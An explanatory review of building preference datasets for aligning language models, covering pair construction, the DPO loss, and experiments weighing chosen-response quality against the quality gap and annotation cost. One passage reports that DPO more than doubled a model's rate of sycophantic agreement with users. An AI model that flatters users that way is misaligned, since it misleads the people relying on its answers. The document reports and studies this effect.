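# Building preference datasets for alignment: selecting data and targeting annotation

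## What a preference dataset contains and how training uses it

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the better one. Developers use such datasets late in training, once a large language model can follow instructions, to make it favour the kind of answer people want. A prompt with its two labelled responses is called a preference pair. The better response is called the chosen response, the worse one is the rejected response, and the difference in quality between them is the quality gap (some papers use delta, margin or contrast).

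Anyone building a preference dataset on a limited budget has to decide what to pay for, and studies disagree about what to prioritize. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of the chosen response matters most. Other studies put more weight on the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses, on which pairs to keep, or on which models write the responses. The disagreement is easier to follow once we know how a pair is made and how training uses it.

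### From a prompt to a pair

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese language models in enough detail to follow a single prompt, such as a school algebra problem, through the whole process.

The team drew most of its prompts at random from data it already had for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the earlier stage in which a model learns to reproduce given responses. Reusing prompts takes almost no effort. Writing new ones takes human time, but a small handwritten set can yield many more. For one mathematics source, the team wrote 2,243 problems by hand, and a language model then produced about 150,000 usable variations on them.

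Next, the SFT model answers the algebra problem four times, with random sampling so that the answers differ. A model that writes candidate responses is called a generator. Here the generator is also the model being trained, so the responses are on-policy. Responses from any other source, such as another model or a person, are off-policy. The four answers are strictly on-policy only at the start of training, because the model changes as it trains and the answers stay fixed. Generating responses takes computing time, which grows with their number and length. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, found experiments with long reasoning traces much more expensive than those with short answers. On-policy data also has to be generated again for each model, while one off-policy dataset can be used for many.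 Liu and colleagues, for example, built separate datasets for their 8-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models.

Next, a second language model, called the judge model, scores each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10. Here the judge is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The four answers might score 9, 7, 7 and 4. Scoring them takes four judge calls, while comparing every pair would take six. With eight answers, scoring would take 8 calls and comparing every pair would take 28. People can also judge answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which human labellers pick the response they prefer from two.

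The answer with a score of 9 becomes the chosen response and the answer with a score of 4 the rejected one, a step that takes essentially no compute. The LLM-jp team then drops pairs whose best answer is too weak, whose scores are too close together, or whose answers differ too much in length. This filtering also takes little compute, but each dropped pair wastes the four generations and four judge calls used to produce it. After filtering, 154,561 pairs remained for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger.

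The last expense, the training run, is small compared with annotation. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 18 hours to test a full set of learning rates on their 32-billion-parameter model, with 64 GPUs per job. One job therefore used at most 1,152 GPU-hours, or roughly $2,300 at the $2 an hour they assume. Their preference dataset had 200,000 prompts, so training cost about a cent per pair. One minute of an annotator's time costs 25 cents at an assumed wage of $15 an hour, and carefully comparing two long answers takes more than a minute.

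### Two uses for the same pairs

Developers can use the finished pairs to train a reward model, or they can train the language model on them directly.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. The dataset contains no such numbers, only comparisons. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

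P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the labels in the dataset are as probable as it can make them. With y_w for the chosen response (the winner) and y_l for the rejected one (the loser), the loss for one pair, the quantity that training pushes down, is:

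reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average score. A penalty with weight β keeps the language model close to the reference model, which is a frozen earlier copy of it. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only near the responses it has learned from, and because without the penalty the language model may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

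All of this hangs on the reward model. A reliable one is hard to train and a poor one can damage everything downstream, which is the case that *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) makes for the alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by starting from the RLHF objective, reward minus penalty, whose ideal solution has a known form. Writing π(y|x) for the probability that a model gives to response y after prompt x:

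π_ideal(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high-reward responses. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, so computing it is impractical. But one can turn the equation around and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_ideal(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and since Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, it cancels. (It would not cancel if the two responses answered different prompts, which is why a pair must share one.) What remains is the implicit reward: β times the log ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. Putting the implicit reward where the reward model's score used to be gives the DPO loss:

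DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) )

The loss falls when the chosen response's probability, relative to the reference model, increases compared with the rejected response's. The formula has no explicit penalty; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the reference model imposes the constraint implicitly.

SFT is simpler than either. Its loss for one response is −log π(y|x), which falls as that response becomes more probable. SFT on a preference dataset uses only the chosen responses and requires neither a reward model nor a reference model.

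The choice between RLHF and DPO changes how training uses the preference pairs. In RLHF, the pairs are used to train a reward model, which then scores new responses that the language model writes. In standard DPO, the language model writes no responses during training and learns only from those in the dataset. Pan and colleagues read earlier experiments as evidence that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than RLHF. They also note that the two methods share an ideal solution only if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds. The assumption fails if, for example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores fits those preferences. The two methods may then produce quite different models.

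### The DPO loss on one pair

Return to the algebra problem and set β to 0.1. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, the word pieces of which it consists. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log probability of −120 and the rejected answer −100. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so at first both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. The table shows what happens when the log probabilities move. (The weight in the last column comes from the gradient, explained below.)

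| Change in log probability | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Chosen rises by 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| Rejected falls by 5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| Chosen rises by 5, rejected falls by 5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Chosen falls by 5, rejected falls by 15 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Chosen falls by 5, rejected rises by 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.313 | 0.73 |

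Raising the chosen answer's log probability by 5 reduces the loss exactly as much as lowering the rejected answer's by 5. The loss can also fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's log probability drops further. In the fourth row, the chosen answer's log probability is −115 and the rejected answer's is −105, so the model is still more likely to write the rejected answer. Because DPO measures change from the reference model, a low loss does not guarantee that the model ranks the two answers correctly.

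The gradient, which tells the training run how to adjust the model's parameters, has two parts:

gradient = −β · σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) · (∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x))

Here r̂ is the implicit reward, and ∇ marks the direction in parameter space that increases the quantity after it. Training moves against the gradient, so the final bracket makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The σ term is the weight in the table. It starts at one half, shrinks as the model learns the pair, and grows when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward. Pairs the model still gets wrong therefore influence training the most. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

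The constant β sets how quickly a pair loses influence on training as the model learns to prefer the chosen answer. Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as common values, while Liu and colleagues used 0.5. At 0.5, a rise of 5 in the chosen answer's log-probability, with the rejected answer's unchanged, reduces the pair's loss to 0.079 and its weight to 0.08.

### What studies mean by quality

The theory treats quality as a score that nobody can observe directly, so researchers have to use a stand-in in experiments, and not all use the same one.

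Pan and colleagues ranked five responses to each prompt as best, high, medium, low and worst, using scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2. These scores have no natural zero, because adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. An average score of −3 for the chosen responses, which occurs in their data, therefore does not mean that those responses were bad. Comparisons of scores within a prompt are more reliable than averages across prompts.

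Judge models instead follow written instructions and return grades. Liu and colleagues had their judge grade safety from 1 to 5 and, for the SFT data, grade accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality on the same scale. Whole-number grades are easy to read but produce many ties. Both kinds of scorer may also reward a spurious feature, a property such as length or formatting that predicts which response wins without making it better. The LLM-jp team told its judge not to penalise differences in the length of the reasoning.

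The measure that needs the least compute is the size of the generator. For part of their data, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen response from Qwen3 32B and the rejected response from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller, without using a judge to score individual pairs. The label is right on average, but both models may answer an easy question correctly, in which case the label is weak evidence of which answer is better.

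The other measures are meant to predict human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect, although Rafailov and colleagues observe that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write an expert answer. A finding about quality in one study may not hold in another that measured quality differently.

### The benchmarks

To find out whether a dataset worked, researchers train a model on it and test the result. Four benchmarks recur:

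- AlpacaEval 2 consists of open-ended requests. A judge model compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is the share of wins. Judges tend to favour longer responses, so the length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would have been at equal length.
- IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format.
- GSM8K consists of school-level mathematics word problems with a single numerical answer.
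- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

Benchmark scores respond very differently to preference training. When Ettinger and colleagues applied DPO to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.8 to 43.3, MATH from 65.1 to 79.6, MMLU from 67.1 to 69.1 and IFEval from 81.7 to 82.0. Studies that compare datasets often rely on AlpacaEval 2 because it moves the most. However, it is also the only one of the four scored by a judge model, so a dataset labeled by a similar judge may have an advantage on it.

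Some effects fall outside all four. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with its user. The rate more than doubled after DPO and remained elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed.

### DPO in current practice

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO in 2023 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO has since become a standard stage in training open models, often in the middle of the sequence. Olmo 3, for example, goes through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards largely from automatic checks, such as running code against tests.

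LLM-jp-4's developers used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.82 out of 10 on a Japanese conversation benchmark, compared with 7.33 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with both at medium reasoning effort. Liu and colleagues do not compare the final model with its SFT checkpoint, so it is unclear how much the preference pairs contributed to that result.

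## The case for spending on the chosen response

In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, Pan and colleagues argue that the chosen responses largely determine how good a model becomes through DPO. The rejected response has to be clearly worse than the chosen one, but making it even worse or selecting it more carefully improves the model little. A team with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues support this argument with theorems about what DPO can learn from a dataset and with experiments that change only the chosen or only the rejected responses.

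### Good answers have to be in the dataset

The DPO loss depends only on responses that appear in the dataset's pairs, so if no pair contains an excellent answer to a prompt, training does not directly make that answer more likely. Pan and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that a training step does not change the probability of a response that has no chance of appearing in a pair.

A companion result shows that when a response does appear in the dataset, its probability rises if it wins comparisons more often than the model's implicit rewards predict, and falls if it wins less often. At the start of training all implicit rewards are zero, which amounts to predicting a 50% win rate, so a response that wins 70% of the time gains probability at first. If the model later overshoots and predicts 80%, the response loses some of that gain. Pan and colleagues conclude that a dataset needs high-quality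 answers among its pairs as well as clear preferences.

The proof of the coverage theorem, in the paper's appendix, assumes that training can change each response's log ratio independently. But a language model computes the probabilities of all responses from one set of parameters, so a change that makes one response more likely affects others too.

The theorem fails even for a much simpler model. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A (good), B (mediocre) and C (poor), and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The model stores one score per response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and trains on a single pair in which A beats B. If training raises A's score by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5, the probabilities become 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. C's probability rises even though C appeared in no pair, because the three probabilities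 must add up to 1.

In real language models, the side effects are larger and harder to predict. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove nearly the same theorem and test it in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, which shares two authors with Pan's paper. After one training step on a single pair, the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. With many pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report this effect.

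When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a shift towards responses unlike any in the dataset. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that DPO raised the probability of an output that was outside the pairs but already likely after SFT. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO also sharply lowered the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses to new prompts in a separate test set. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) derives how the change in any response's probability depends on how its hidden embeddings (the model's internal representations of it) align with those of the pair, but leaves open which responses gain the most in general.

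The coverage theorem cannot hold literally, because then DPO could not improve a model on any benchmark, since the benchmark's prompts are not in the training data. A weaker version is still plausible, in which a good answer missing from the dataset gains probability only indirectly, for example by resembling a chosen response, and the probability that DPO frees up may go to a bad answer instead. This is a reason to put good answers in the dataset, but it does not establish how much they are worth.

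### The ideal model under DPO

A second theorem (4.3) describes the model that would minimise the DPO loss exactly. Write π_w for the distribution of chosen responses and π_l for the distribution of rejected ones. Then:

π_DPO(y|x) ∝ (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β) · π_ref(y|x)

Compared with the reference model, the ideal model gives a higher probability to each response that is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. This result assumes that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws, whereas in practice a builder usually picks one by comparing it with the other. It also assumes that the model can represent any probability distribution over responses. It does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption.

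Suppose β is 1 and the three earlier responses, A, B and C, make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the chosen responses, while the rejected ones follow the reference model. For A, the formula gives (0.6 / 0.2) × 0.2 = 0.6. For B and C, it gives 0.3 and 0.1, so the ideal model reproduces the chosen distribution. The table adds three variations.

| Dataset | Chosen (A, B, C) | Rejected (A, B, C) | Ideal model (A, B, C) |
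|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| Worse rejects: less B, more C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.52, 0.43, 0.05 |
| Worse rejects: less A, more C | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.76, 0.19, 0.05 |
| Better chosen | 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 |

Better chosen responses raise A to 0.80. Worse rejected responses can lower it to 0.52, because training then pushes less hard against the mediocre answer B. Both results fit the view of Pan and colleagues, but the third row fits it less well. If we grade A, B and C as 2, 1 and 0, the two sets of worse rejected responses have the same average quality, 0.7, but one leads to 0.52 and the other to 0.76 because they differ in how often the good answer, A, is rejected.

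Halving A's share of the rejected responses changes its ratio exactly as much as doubling its share of the chosen ones, so the formula does not favour the chosen side. Pan and colleagues make the narrower point that two sets of rejected responses can lead to similar models if they differ only in answers that are rare among the chosen. In practice, this means that keeping good answers out of the rejected set matters more than which bad answers are in it.

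The theorem is also a weak guide to the size of any effect. When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the ideal model is no better than the chosen responses, and Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. But when β is 0.5, A reaches 0.89 with the starting dataset, well above its 60% share of the chosen responses. At 0.1, the value they use in their experiments, the exponent is 10 and A exceeds 0.999 in all four rows, so the formula gives practically the same model for every dataset. Real training stops long before that point, so experiments are needed to determine how much each side of the pair matters.

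### The five-tier experiment

Pan and colleagues started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned but not yet trained on preferences. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with responses from several models, and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a collection of human-written conversations. Each prompt had five responses, which their reward model had ranked from best to worst. In one series of runs, they always used the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen response from low to best. In the other, they always used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected response from high to worst.

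Their main evidence comes from UltraFeedback. Improving the chosen response by 4.0 points on the reward model's scale raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, from 25.8 to 26.7, 30.9 and finally 36.5. Lowering the rejected response by 5.3 points raised the score by 2.9, from 33.6 to 34.2, 34.5 and 36.5. The SFT model scored 12.7. Per point of reward, improving the chosen response helped about five times as much as worsening the rejected one.

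Two of these datasets share the high-tier response. One uses it as the chosen response, paired with the worst response at an average gap of 5.3, and the resulting model scored 30.9. The other uses it as the rejected response, paired with the best response, and its model scored higher, at 33.6, even though the gap was only 2.3.

The results on the other benchmarks are less clear. The next table shows the total change over each series and adds TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

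| Benchmark | UltraFeedback, better chosen | UltraFeedback, worse rejected | Open Assistant 2, better chosen | Open Assistant 2, worse rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | +10.7 | +2.9 | +5.7 | +1.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +6.1 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| MMLU | +3.4 | +2.3 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| GSM8K | +1.1 | +1.4 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| IFEval | +0.9 | +1.4 | +5.8 | +0.2 |

All ten series end higher than they began as the chosen responses improve. Pan and colleagues describe this climb as universal, but five series dip along the way, by up to 0.7 points. These dips may be noise, since each score is an average of three runs and the tables have no error bars.

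Their claim that the rejected responses show no steady trend is harder to defend. It holds on Open Assistant 2, but on UltraFeedback, scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval all rose at every step as the rejected responses got worse. Making the rejected responses worse raised GSM8K and IFEval scores slightly more than making the chosen responses better did. The large advantage of better chosen responses on UltraFeedback comes mostly from AlpacaEval 2, and partly from TruthfulQA and MMLU.

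Open Assistant 2 also shows that good chosen responses do not guarantee a good dataset. The SFT model scored 74.3 on IFEval before preference training, and training on each of the seven Open Assistant 2 datasets lowered that score, to between 66.5 and 72.7. The weakest chosen responses led to the largest drop, which fits the general argument, but even the best available ones led to some drop. AlpacaEval 2 scores rose in every case, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the loss.

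### Separating quality from the gap

When the rejected response is fixed, a better chosen response also widens the quality gap, so the gains above could partly come from the gap. To separate the two effects, Pan and colleagues recombined UltraFeedback responses into six datasets. The table orders them by the average reward score of their chosen responses.

| Average chosen score | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
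|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 76.9 | 81.2 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 64.7 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 64.2 | 75.1 | 80.5 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 64.0 | 74.2 | 80.8 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 61.9 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 62.6 | 72.3 | 78.0 |

AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval follow the chosen score all the way down. Neither follows the gap: the dataset with the widest gap comes third.

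The first two rows have identical chosen responses, and the wider gap adds 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. The next two rows also share their chosen responses, and a gap more than three times as wide adds 0.8. Better chosen responses add more when datasets have nearly equal gaps. At a gap of about 3.5, they raise the score from 24.3 to 33.0, a gain of 8.7. At about 1.4, they raise it from 21.3 to 28.4, a gain of 7.1.

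Pan and colleagues also report gains of 4.6 and 3.0 from widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses while keeping the quality of the chosen responses roughly constant. These figures overstate the gap's effect, because the chosen responses in the wide-gap datasets were also better, by 0.6 and 1.4 points of reward. The comparisons with identical chosen responses isolate the effect better.

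This experiment supports Pan and colleagues' view better than the five tiers do. Improving the chosen responses helped more than widening the gap on every benchmark they report. Better chosen responses at a similar gap added between 0.7 and 3.1 points on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K, while a wider gap with the same chosen responses never added more than 0.9 and slightly lowered GSM8K. But the smallest average gap was 1.34, so the experiment does not show how DPO behaves when the two responses are nearly equal. Pan and colleagues accept that DPO has little to learn from in that case.

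### One reward model defines quality

Every tier and gap in these experiments comes from a single reward model's scores. If that model rewards spurious features such as length, "better chosen responses" partly means longer ones. The tiers may also differ in their mix of sources, since stronger generators presumably produced more of the best responses.

Pan and colleagues anticipate the objection. They needed one scale for responses from many sources, so they compared their reward model with a judge model on UltraFeedback. The two models' rankings differed on 10,000 prompts, and DPO gave better results with the data selected by the reward model. This is a reason to prefer the reward model to the judge, but it does not show that people would agree with its scores. The improvements on MMLU and TruthfulQA are more reassuring. Neither benchmark uses a judge model, so a preference shared by the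 reward model and the AlpacaEval judge cannot explain them.

An older study, *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024), provides a partial check with different scorers. It sampled 16 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and scored them with reward models based on Pythia, a different model family. Two of the selection policies it compared always chose the best response, but one rejected the worst of the other 15 and the other rejected one of them at random. Pan and colleagues cite the result as evidence that the two policies perform similarly.

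That is partly right. On an earlier version of AlpacaEval, rejecting the worst response gave win rates of 72.5% with one set of prompts and 69.2% with another, while rejecting a random one gave 70.0% and 69.9%. With standard errors of about 2.6 points, these differences mean little. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, rejecting the worst response gave scores of 5.34 and 5.24. Rejecting a random one gave 5.07 and 5.04, both below the model's score of 5.12 before DPO.

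Khaki and colleagues suggest that a rejected response picked at random is sometimes a good one, which makes the training signal noisy. With 15 candidates, a random pick is one of the next-best three one time in five. This is the problem in the third row of the worked example, where the ideal model depends on how often good answers are rejected. Spending little on the rejected response is acceptable as long as it is not a good answer.

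### How to spend the budget

The most direct way to get better chosen responses is to sample more candidates and keep the best, but the returns diminish quickly. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 4 responses is expected to score about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8, and the best of 64 about 2.3. Each step quadruples the number of responses to generate and score. The calculation also assumes accurate scores, and a larger sample gives the scorer more chances to pick a response that it overrates.

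The choice of the rejected response starts to matter again when many responses are sampled per prompt. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave worse results as the number of samples grew. The study tested 21 ways of forming pairs on four models and recommends a rejected response that scores about two standard deviations below the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of roughly 30 samples falls near that point, so a builder who takes 8 or 16 samples can still reject the worst. The study agrees with Pan and colleagues that seeking ever-worse rejected responses is not worthwhile, but it disagrees about how much the choice matters, calling the position of the rejected response critical.

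A stronger generator can supply better answers than the model being trained would find in many attempts. Pan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an improver model polished the trained model's own responses before they became the chosen ones, and human editors could do the same. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes a method called filtered DPO, which uses the reward model to compare the chosen response with the current model's own answer and drops the pair from training if the model's answer scores higher. A builder could use the same comparison to find the chosen responses that most need replacing.

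Sometimes the prompt limits the quality of the answer. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) sampled responses to 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts and found that vague or incomplete prompts lowered the score of even the best response. They then sampled two answers to each of 32,000 prompts. If the weaker answer scored too low, GPT-4o criticised the prompt and rewrote it, up to three times. After DPO on the revised data, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores were 18.8 for Llama 3 8B and 14.6 for Mistral 7B, compared with 11.9 and 13.0 on the original data.

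Lee and colleagues' prompt rewriting cost about $0.0026 per sample, or $83 for all 32,000. In the same tests on Llama 3 8B, having a model revise the responses instead gave 11.8, no better than leaving them alone, so automatically polishing the answers does not always help. The tests do not isolate the effect of better chosen responses, because clearer prompts improved the weaker responses too. Human checkers found that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept their original intent. Results were more mixed when the model generated new training data over several rounds. In two set-ups, rewriting prompts added less than a point to length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, while in a third it raised the ordinary AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 18.4 to 25.5.

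Builders can save money on the rejected response. When they sample several candidates to find a good answer, they can use any clearly worse candidate as the rejected one. The saving is largest when people compare the responses. Finding the best of five takes four comparisons, while ranking all five can take seven. At one minute per comparison and $15 an hour, finding the best costs $1.00 per prompt, while a full ranking can cost $1.75. Once annotators have chosen the best, a reward model can pick the rejected response from the other four at almost no cost.

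## The case for securing the gap between the two responses

Paying to improve the chosen responses makes sense only if someone can supply better ones. Sometimes nobody can, because the task is too hard or the model already writes as well as any generator the builder can afford. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference training can still work if the chosen response is reliably better than the rejected one. The model can learn how to improve from the difference between the two responses, and can become better than both.

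The hypothesis is that for some natural preference pairs, the chosen response is no better than what the model can already write, so imitating it would not help, yet training on the pair makes the model better than that response. This does not imply that every pair with a quality gap is useful, and Geng and colleagues found some that do harm.

### Gaps made to order

In their simplest experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced quality with the number of bold section headings in a response. When a prompt asked for bold sections, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 of them on average. After DPO training on pairs in which the chosen response had three sections and the rejected one had two, it averaged 81.1. With the labels reversed it averaged 1.1, and with three sections in both responses it averaged 6.1, almost the same as before training.

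No pair contained a response with 80 headings, yet such responses became normal after training, which is further evidence that Pan and colleagues' coverage theorem does not hold literally. A language model can evidently learn a direction from its pairs and extrapolate well beyond them. It can also go too far, as in the example Geng and colleagues print, where the trained model put nearly every word in bold. The gap supplied a direction but no stopping point, and overshooting on real quality would be harder to notice than excessive bolding.

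A second experiment used real differences in quality. The chosen responses were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's own answers to 50,000 prompts, so none were better than what the model already produced. The rejected responses came from the smaller Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Training on these pairs raised the 8B model's average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels swapped lowered it to 63.2. Both changes are in the predicted direction but small, and half of the gain comes from IFEval.

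### Model size in place of a judge

The larger test was a comparison with an existing recipe, the one used to build the preference data for Tülu 3. Tülu 3's developers had strong models with up to 72 billion parameters answer about 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the answers, and each pair combined the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. The scoring cost roughly $10,000, or just under 4 cents a prompt.

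Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, which is also the model that Pan and colleagues trained. They changed everything else:

1. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct answers every prompt, and its answer is always the chosen response.
2. Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, the next smaller model in the same family, writes every rejected response.
3. Nobody scores anything, because the larger model's answer counts as the better one. Without duplicate prompts, this gives 264,806 pairs.
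4. DPO trains the 8B model on these pairs or a subset of them, using a version of the loss that divides each log ratio by the length of the response.

Generating the responses takes about 6% of the computation that the original recipe needs. The table compares the result with two other weak pairings and with the Tülu 3 data. The averages cover 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen generator's average | Trained model's average | MATH | GSM8K | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
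|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 72.5 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 75.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 80.4 | 32.8 |

The 0.4-point lead over the Tülu 3 data is best read as a tie, because a difference that small could easily come from the choice of random seed. Geng and colleagues kept the best of five seeds for their top setup, as Tülu 3's developers did. A tie is still a strong result, since GPT-4o rated the 3B model's chosen responses at an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the Tülu 3 data.

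However, although the 3B generator is no stronger than the 8B model on average, it leads on seven of the 11 benchmarks, and its MATH score of 63.1 is twice the 8B model's 31.2. Those seven benchmarks account for about 85% of the total gain, so much of the improvement may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The 1.5B generator is a cleaner test because it trails the 8B model by 11.4 points on average and by 9.8 on GSM8K. Training the 8B model to prefer the 1.5B model's answers to those of the 0.5B model still raised its GSM8K score by 3.8 points. This supports the strong form of the hypothesis, but the average gain was only 2.1 points, a third of the gain from the 3B generator.

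Model size was also a good substitute for the judge's labels. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the 3B-over-1.5B pairs. When Geng and colleagues relabelled the pairs with GPT-4o's choices, the trained model averaged 62.9 instead of 63.4. The two sets of labels differed on about one pair in five, so training evidently tolerates a good deal of noise. Geng and colleagues compare the 80.5% with an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time, but the two figures are not really comparable, because answers from two models of different sizes are probably easier to rank than the pairs people usually see.

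On harder questions, the size label may carry much less information. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked size-based pairs against known answers on search and reasoning tasks. The larger models were right more often, but only 18 to 24% of pairs had one correct and one incorrect response. In most of the other pairs, both responses were wrong.

The recipe also worked on a second starting model. It raised the average score of OLMo 2 7B SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for the preference data that the model's developers had built with much stronger models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results, with data from a single pair of generators doing consistently worse than data from many.

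### How wide the gap has to be

Geng and colleagues paired the seven Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, which range from 0.5B to 72B parameters, in all 21 possible combinations. For each pair, they built a dataset with the larger model's answer as the chosen response and trained Tülu 3 8B SFT on it. To measure the gap between the models in each pair, they had GPT-4o grade 10,000 responses from each model on a five-point scale and compared the averages.

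Performance rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 dataset followed the same trend, although its developers built it quite differently. An average gap of 0.55 is modest. It would result if the chosen response were one grade better in 55% of pairs and tied in the rest.

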